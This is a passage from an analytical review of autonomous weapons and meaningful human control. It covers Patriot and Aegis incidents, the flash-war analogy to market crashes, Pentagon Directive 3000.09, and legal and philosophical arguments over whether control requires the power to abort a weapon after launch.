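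Some of Bode and Watts's cases do not point to excessive trust. When the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Aegis correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew believed it was descending. It is also unclear whether the Tor-M1, or the Buk that destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, was in automatic mode. Bode and Watts selected disasters for close study, and nobody investigates the cases in which an operator correctly cancels a shot, so their work shows how supervision fails but not how often.

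*Machine Failing* (2024) offers a rival explanation that puts less weight on the people at the console. It attributes several military accidents, including the Patriot shootings, to flaws in how the armed forces acquire and develop software. Hawley would agree with at least part of this, since he complains that the Pentagon fixes its requirements early and tests the nearly finished system too late to redesign it. If so, an override can end up substituting for repairs that should have been made years earlier.

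### From a fast weapon to a flash war

Scharre worries less about one autonomous weapon making one mistake than about what happens when both sides have such weapons. He calls the result a "flash war", and the argument that one could happen has four steps.

Speed gives an advantage in combat. A vehicle that must destroy an incoming rocket-propelled grenade cannot wait for its driver to approve the shot. Rivals therefore automate, even reluctantly. Scharre likes to quote Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, who asked how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that made bad decisions, but faster. According to Klare's review, Scharre also observes that the main reason for building fully autonomous weapons seems to be the assumption that others might, a fear that could be self-fulfilling. When the rival systems meet, nobody knows how they will interact,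 because both sides keep their software secret and neither has been able to test its own against the other's. One machine's response then triggers the other's, and the exchange escalates before people understand that it has begun.

The model for this is the stock market's flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index was at one point down nearly 1,000 points, or about 9 per cent, but regained well over half of that by the close. According to the report that the two US market regulators published that September, a large investor's program was selling stock-index futures at a rate tied to trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed traders passed the contracts back and forth among themselves, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. At 2:45 p.m. an automatic mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the futures for five seconds. When trading resumed,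 prices steadied and then began to recover.

Knight Capital, a trading firm, was less fortunate on 1 August 2012. Faulty software sent millions of unintended orders to the market over about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. People were present throughout and were trying to stop it. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's later order, they made things worse at one point by removing the new code from the servers where it was working properly. The tactical director who readied the launchers made a similar mistake.

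As Scharre acknowledges, the comparison breaks down when it comes to stopping. "There is no referee to call time-out in war," he told the Carnegie Council. An exchange can halt everyone at once, so no trader loses by pausing. A navy that switches off its defences for five seconds while the enemy's missiles keep coming may lose a ship. The exchanges also cancelled more than 20,000 of the worst trades after the flash crash, and nobody can cancel a sinking. (Even in markets the referee's mercy has limits, since most of Knight's trades stood.)

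### What a delay costs

A human supervisor is one kind of circuit breaker, and simple arithmetic shows when that is enough. If a system keeps repeating an error until someone stops it, then

wrong actions = delay before the stop × actions per unit of time.

Suppose a supervisor needs 20 seconds to notice an error, understand it and stop the system. In that time, a weapon that fires every 4 seconds will fire 20 ÷ 4 = 5 wrong shots, and a system that acts 10 times a second will take 20 × 10 = 200 wrong actions. To limit the second system to 5 wrong actions, the supervisor would have to stop it within half a second, which is too little time to understand the error, but an automatic breaker could act that fast.

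But an automatic breaker needs something to measure. An exchange can use a fall in price, whatever the cause. A weapon's software can count shots, but the count is the same whether they are fired at enemy missiles or at airliners. A cap of three engagements before a person must authorise more, for example, would limit the damage from an error however fast the weapon fired, but it would also leave 17 missiles of a 20-missile attack unanswered until the person responded. Such a cap would count as the intervention by another system that Roff and Moyes allow, though it would not have saved the Tornado, which was destroyed in a single engagement.

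Both kinds of breaker also have drawbacks when they work. After the F-18 incident, the Air Force allowed Patriot crews to fire only with its specific authorisation. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get authorisation, so the rule in effect took the Patriot out of the war, though luckily no more ballistic missiles came.

### The Pentagon's rules

Directive 3000.09, the policy that Scharre's team wrote, dates from November 2012. The revised version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines a supervised autonomous weapon as one designed so that operators can intervene and terminate engagements, including after a malfunction, before damage reaches an unacceptable level. An off switch alone does not meet this definition. The weapon in the example above, which acts 10 times a second, would qualify only if 200 wrong actions were acceptable.

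The directive also requires autonomous weapons to complete engagements within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intend. A system that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. This requirement is an automatic circuit breaker and has the same weakness as others. It would not have protected the F-18, because the software had classified the false track as a ballistic missile, which the batteries were there to shoot down.

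None of this requires a human in the loop. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that senior officers often talk as though American policy requires one, but it does not. Supervised weapons that defend crewed bases and vehicles against very fast or very large attacks are exempt from the senior review that other autonomous weapons must pass. Hawley is sceptical of such policies. Air defence had worked for about 20 years under a requirement for "positive human control" that nobody clearly defined, and he says a "warm body" at the console satisfied it in practice.

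The directive's wording may already have changed. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and yearly reviews after that. Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary in June to warn against a rapid revision that curtailed human judgement. His letter said that the existing directive ensures, among other things, the ability to terminate an engagement. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* reports that the update was still pending in July. It also points out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy restrict their use.

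### How likely is a flash war?

Scharre himself raises some of the best objections to the flash war scenario. In the 2018 talk he conceded that such a war between physical weapons was "probably not that plausible", because ships and aircraft move slowly enough for people to begin to react. In the 80,000 Hours interview, which appears to date from late 2025, he said missiles might take 20 minutes to arrive, an exchange of salvos several hours, and even a lightning invasion days. He also said there are no real historical examples of accidental wars.

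The arms race that is supposed to drive this process has also been slower than the rhetoric suggests. On a Carnegie Council podcast about six years after the book, Scharre cited estimates that the US military spent about 1 per cent of its budget on AI, and said "That is not an arms race." Armies also resist new ways of fighting. Scharre expects drones to gain autonomy gradually over the next five to ten years, and thinks combat too fast for people to manage might be 30 or 40 years away. These dates may not be firm, since he said in the same interview that AI developments he had once expected around 2040 were already happening.

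These objections work well against a war that is over before anyone can make a phone call, but less well against a smaller clash. Drones might exchange fire for a few seconds, leaving leaders hours to decide how to respond to the deaths without knowing whether the other side intended the attack. Something like the first stage happened on 25 March 2003, when a Patriot battery locked onto an American F-16 and the pilot attacked it. The incident went no further, presumably because both belonged to the same military and, unlike two hostile states, had a common superior who could resolve it.

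Cyberspace worries Scharre more because programs there can interact in milliseconds, without comparable physical delays. By late 2025, he still saw no good equivalent of a circuit breaker for war. He liked the idea of a speed limit but did not know how it would work. He pictured people in fast battles as coaches on the sidelines, able to change the general instructions but not to intervene in a particular play.

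The one binding rule Scharre would choose for nuclear forces is that people keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had already agreed on this for the United States and China, and he wanted Russia and the other nuclear powers to join. He admitted outsiders could hardly verify compliance, because it depends on software and procedures rather than silos that a satellite can count. But he thought a country that considers automated launch unwise has reason to avoid it whatever its rivals do.

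## Whether control requires the power to stop a weapon after activation

The Patriot shootings show that people can make poor use of the power to stop a weapon, but not that control is possible without that power. Some campaigners hold that a weapon is under meaningful human control only if a person can stop it after activation, so they treat this power as necessary. That is stronger than saying that the power helps, since many things improve control without being required for it. It also differs from saying that the power is enough for control, which few people would defend.

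The word "stop" is also ambiguous. The claim may be that someone must be able to halt every munition until impact, or only the attack as a whole before it is over. Moyes's artillery commander, who can hold back the remaining shells but not recall those in the air, meets only the second requirement.

### Who demands it

The clearest demand for the power to stop a weapon after activation came from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which the roboticist Noel Sharkey co-founded in 2009. In a statement to the CCW in May 2014, ICRAC set three minimum conditions for meaningful human control. A commander must have full awareness of the target area and be able to react to any change since the attack was planned. Someone must think actively about the attack, with time to weigh the target and the likely harm. There must also be a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly. *A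 Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (Crootof 2016) compares ICRAC's statement with later definitions.

ICRAC used the word "attack", so it may not have meant that someone must be able to recall every projectile. It also did not object to fast defensive guns. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2020), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control*, quote a passage from the same statement in which ICRAC describes these systems as posing a very low risk to civilians and being watched by people who can shut them down rapidly.

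In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, Sharkey (2018) calls for more than a stop switch and grades forms of control by how well they suit human reasoning. People deliberate when they have time, and otherwise rely on quick automatic reasoning, which suppresses doubt and ignores missing evidence. The political theorist Elke Schwarz draws on this work in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* and adds that faster machines leave people less time to deliberate. A person with three seconds to veto a shot, for example, will probably not deliberate.

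*Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic (IHRC), calls for a ban on weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control, and wants that control over each individual attack. It says that control gives people the potential to intervene if a weapon malfunctions or someone hacks it, but it presents this as a benefit of control and never lists an abort function as a condition. One of its main precedents even suggests that control does not require the power to stop a weapon after activation. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits antipersonnel mines that the victim sets off, but not those that a soldier detonates by remote control. The soldier decides when to detonate the mine and against whom, but cannot stop the explosion after pressing the button.

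### The duty to cancel or suspend

The legal argument for the necessity claim rests on Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I. Set out step by step, it goes like this:

1. Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive.
2. People who have a duty to do something must keep the means of doing it.
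3. Once an autonomous weapon is active, they can cancel its attack only by stopping the weapon.
4. Therefore they may use such a weapon only if someone can stop it.

The second premise is the doubtful one. Taken strictly, it would outlaw ordinary artillery, because nobody can call off a shell in the last seconds of its flight. Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, two American military lawyers, argued in *Out of the Loop* (2013) that autonomous weapons are not unlawful in themselves and that attackers owe civilians feasible precautions. The Protocol's wording only partly supports limiting the duty to cancel an attack to what is feasible. The word "feasible" appears in the neighbouring duties to verify targets and choose weapons carefully, but not in the duty to cancel. However, the ICRC's study of customary law describes that duty as doing everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack.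 When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty extends only to people with the authority and the practical possibility to cancel.

But feasibility depends partly on what an army did earlier. An army that buys a munition without a receiver can hardly use the missing receiver later as an excuse for not stopping it. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, object for a similar reason to the Dutch government's view that commanders can exercise enough control at the planning stage. On that view, a state still owes civilians a duty of care while the weapon is searching, but its agents may no longer be able to influence what happens. The ICRC likewise says that people make the legal judgements when they launch an attack, but that they remain responsible while the weapon operates.

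The law does seem to support a more modest rule, that attackers must prefer a weapon that someone can stop when one is available. Attackers must take feasible precautions in choosing their weapons, so a commander with two equally effective munitions may have to use the one that accepts an abort command. But this does not show that the other munition is always beyond control.

### Mistakes and changed circumstances

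The practical argument for requiring the power to stop a weapon doesn't depend on any treaty. Machines make mistakes their users don't foresee, and circumstances change after launch. If only a person who can stop the weapon can correct for these problems, control requires someone with that power.

Amoroso and Tamburrini give good evidence for the first premise. Researchers have made image-recognition systems mistake turtles for rifles and school buses for ostriches. A person would rarely make such errors, so a machine that makes fewer mistakes than people overall may still make some that an operator would notice at once.

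The weaker premise of the practical argument is that only a person can correct for errors after activation. A timer or a small search area also limits the damage, and a supervisor may miss the error, as the Patriot crews did. But a timer cannot respond to something nobody anticipated. The argument therefore shows that the power to stop a weapon is useful, but proves it necessary only where something unforeseen is likely to matter before the weapon finishes operating.

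### Weapons that nobody can recall

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, reject ICRAC's conditions outright. They point out that commanders have lacked perfect knowledge of the target area "since at least the invention of the catapult", and that nobody can abort a thrown rock. They count a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range as in control, even though the pilot may have only seconds to decide and has only the information that sensors and computers provide. They argue that a definition implying that control has hardly ever existed in war cannot be used to identify what is new about autonomy.

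Their own account has three components. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. Second, they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they act lawfully. Third, the weapon is designed and tested, and the operators are trained, to ensure effective control over its use. A missile that nobody can recall can meet all three, because a trained operator understands how it will behave and where its limits are.

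Crootof adds that a strict abort requirement could lead to more deaths. A commander might send a piloted bomber instead of a precision-guided munition, which would put the crew at risk and perhaps kill more civilians. She would reject any definition of control that increases the danger to soldiers and civilians. That limit seems reasonable, but it counts against an abort function only where adding one would make the weapon less accurate or less available.

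A better reply to the catapult example is that a rock cannot choose a second target. Horowitz and Scharre partly concede this when they write that a malfunctioning autonomous weapon could engage many wrong targets. They also include real-time supervision, with the ability to turn the system off, in their account of how people control automatic defences. Their examples refute the claim that every weapon needs a stop function, but leave open whether a weapon that keeps choosing targets needs one.

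The memorandum from Human Rights Watch and IHRC compares poison gas with shells for a different purpose, but the comparison is useful here. Nobody can recall a cloud of gas or a shell, but the user of a shell has more control because its effects are easier to foresee. A 1969 report by the UN secretary-general said that people can control chemical and biological agents in the air only as far as they can predict the weather. The effects of a munition that wanders for hours in search of a target are also hard to foresee, and an abort function is one way to compensate for that.

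### Jamming and hacking

A person can stop a distant weapon only through some kind of link. Sauer (2014), in *Autonome Waffensysteme*, lists the military drawbacks: an enemy may jam or hijack the link, its signals can reveal the weapon's position, and commands arrive late. (Frank Sauer's name is also on ICRAC's 2014 statement, so he presumably did not think these drawbacks decisive.)

Designers can reduce the risk of hijacking by making the link carry nothing except a command to stop. An enemy who took it over could then waste the munition but could not redirect it. Jamming is harder to deal with, because designers must decide what the weapon does when it loses contact with its operator. If it continues its attack, an enemy can end human supervision by jamming the link. If it aborts, an enemy can use a jammer to defend against it. The power to stop a weapon is therefore unreliable and can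 make the weapon easier to defeat, but this does not prove that humans keep control without it.

### Control as responsiveness to reasons

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose two conditions for control, neither of which is the power to stop a weapon after activation. Tracking requires the whole system, including the people and institutions around the machine, to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and the relevant facts of the situation. Tracing requires the outcome to be traceable to at least one person who helped design or use the system and who understood both what it could do and that others might rightly hold that person responsible.

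They take the idea from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. Fischer and Ravizza imagine a learner who steers a driving-school car to the right. If she had tried to go left, the instructor would have used the dual controls to make the car go right anyway. She could not have made the car go anywhere else, but she still guided it, because the turn came from her own response to reasons. If people can control an outcome without being able to prevent it, a commander might control a weapon without being able to stop it.

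Suppose one munition has an abort button, but its operator sees only a green light. Another has no abort button, but its designers programmed it to act on the commander's reasons for not firing, so it turns away whenever it detects a red cross or a crowd near the target. The second munition does better on tracking because it responds better to those reasons.

But, like any automatic cut-off, it responds only to reasons that someone foresaw. When a new reason arises, such as a ceasefire, a person with a communications link to the weapon may be the only part of the system that can respond to it. In some settings, tracking can therefore require that a person be able to stop the weapon after activation, even though the account does not make this ability a condition of control.

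Johannes Himmelreich, whom Amoroso and Tamburrini quote, defines a commander's control more exactly. A commander controls an outcome if giving a certain order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and not giving that order would prevent it in all of them. This definition does not require the commander to be able to do anything after giving the order. But, as Amoroso and Tamburrini point out, the commander needs good grounds for believing that the real battlefield resembles the one he or she has in mind. Those grounds are weaker if the area is crowded, other machines are operating there, or the weapon searches for a long time.

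### Control that varies with the weapon

Amoroso and Tamburrini, a lawyer and a philosopher of science, conclude that no single form of control suits every weapon. They want human control to do three jobs: to catch failures before they harm civilians, to ensure that someone is answerable, and to keep decisions about people's lives with moral agents. They adapt five levels of control from Sharkey:

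1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks, and a person can override it.
5. A program selects and attacks without human involvement after activation.

Amoroso and Tamburrini propose that by default a person must choose the target, with or without a program's suggestions. States could agree on exceptions through if-then rules about what the weapon does, where it operates and how it works. For example, if a weapon only defends against objects such as missiles, and its surroundings are sufficiently predictable, a supervisor with a veto is enough. In a desert or on the high seas, it might be enough for a person to approve each attack. The proposal rules out weapons operating without human involvement unless the limits on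 time and area are so tight that a person is really making the targeting decisions.

Their scale measures who chooses the target, not who can stop the weapon afterwards. They place most homing missiles at the highest level of human control because a person has chosen the target, even if nobody can call the missile back. They do not accept a veto as enough control for offensive weapons. So in their view, the power to stop a weapon is not always necessary and is usually not enough.

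A strict default with listed exceptions seems more plausible than a uniform rule, but states would have to agree on the exceptions. Amoroso and Tamburrini want the default to cover any weapon not on the list, so that a deadlock over exceptions would result in more human control. That works only if states accept the default first, and in November 2026 they could not even agree to negotiate a binding treaty.

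Merel Ekelhof's *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* starts from military practice and places control in the targeting process as a whole. Horowitz and Scharre describe how this works in an air strike on a fixed target. Lawyers, staff and commanders identify the target and authorise the strike, the pilot carries it out, and computers guide the bomb. Anyone who asks only whether the pilot can stop the bomb overlooks most of the people who could have prevented the strike.

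Ekelhof's approach fits planned strikes well, but it fits less well when the weapon finds a target nobody knew about, because the earlier decisions were not about that target. Spreading control over many people may also leave nobody with both the information and the authority to stop the weapon. Aurel Sari observed in 2026 that the components of a networked weapon may change with the circumstances, which makes this problem worse.

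Schwarz doubts that even the person at the screen keeps meaningful control. She describes an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. An operator who does not know a system works this way cannot tell when to distrust it, and frequent software updates may make what the operator has learned out of date. Speed adds to the problem, and Schwarz quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener's warning about fast machines, that "we may not know until too late, when to turn it off".

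Schwarz's argument is mainly about whether a stop function is enough. It also weakens the case for the alternatives, because a person who picks from an AI system's list of targets depends on the same opaque software before launch. But her example of the Phalanx gun, which finishes in seconds, suggests that speed alone does not make control meaningless. People can understand a narrow, well-tested system in advance even if they cannot keep up with it in action. Schwarz still thinks meaningful human control is useful as a legal concept, because it can preserve a minimum of human involvement.

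### Four cases

The table applies these accounts to four weapons. Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss weapons like the first three, but the other verdicts are inferences from each account's conditions.

| Weapon | Someone must be able to stop it | Horowitz and Scharre | Tracking and tracing | Amoroso and Tamburrini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homing missile, 30-second flight, no link | Not controlled | Controlled, if the pilot is informed and trained | Probably controlled, since little can change | Controlled, if a person chose the target |
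| Ship's automatic gun | Controlled only if the crew can act in time | Controlled | Depends on how well it tells missiles from airliners | Supervision with a veto is enough |
| Munition that searches for hours, with a link | Meets this condition | Depends on the operator's information | Depends on what the operator can see and do | A veto is not enough; a person must choose the targets |
| The same munition, jammed | Not controlled | Depends on what the operator knew at launch | Fails if new reasons arise that it cannot detect | Not controlled, unless time and area are very limited |

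The homing missile is the hardest case for the claim that control requires the power to stop a weapon after activation. During a 30-second flight, a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 400 metres, so a civilian could drive into danger after launch. But if a supervisor needs 20 seconds to notice the car and react, a link for aborting the attack would help only if the car appeared in the first ten seconds. Adding such a link seems unlikely to turn an uncontrolled weapon into a controlled one, because most of the control comes from what the pilot knows before firing.

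The crew may be unable to prevent the ship's gun from firing a first mistaken burst, but they can switch it off before it fires at something else. They can also leave it off when airliners are near. A stop function is valuable here because the gun, unlike the missile, can fire again after a mistake.

The necessity claim is strongest for munitions that search for their targets. Israel's Harpy NG, a newer version of the Harpy, can search for radars for up to nine hours, compared with the missile's 30-second flight. During a nine-hour search, the enemy could move a radar next to a hospital. A commander cannot know at launch what will be true hours later, so either someone must be able to call off the weapon or it must be used in an area where such changes cannot matter. A stop signal is enough to call off the munition after a ceasefire, because the operator learns of the ceasefire by other means.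 To catch a misidentified target, the operator also needs current information about what the munition is about to hit.

When an enemy jams the link, the munition's software and orders stay the same, but the operator can no longer act on new information. A sensible test is whether the commander would have been justified in launching the munition without a link. Such a launch may be justified over an empty stretch of sea, in which case the munition can carry on. It is probably not justified over a town, so there the munition should stop attacking as soon as it loses contact.

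The 1907 Hague convention on sea mines is a precedent for such a rule. It required unanchored contact mines to become harmless at most an hour after the person who laid them stopped controlling them. An hour would be far too long over a town, but the principle still applies, and the deactivation clause in the UN draft of December 2025 would have allowed a built-in mechanism of this kind. The person who sets this mechanism before launch still has some control over the jammed munition, even though nobody can now stop it. Armies may be reluctant to set the mechanism strictly because they want these munitions for attacks on air defences, where they should expect jamming.
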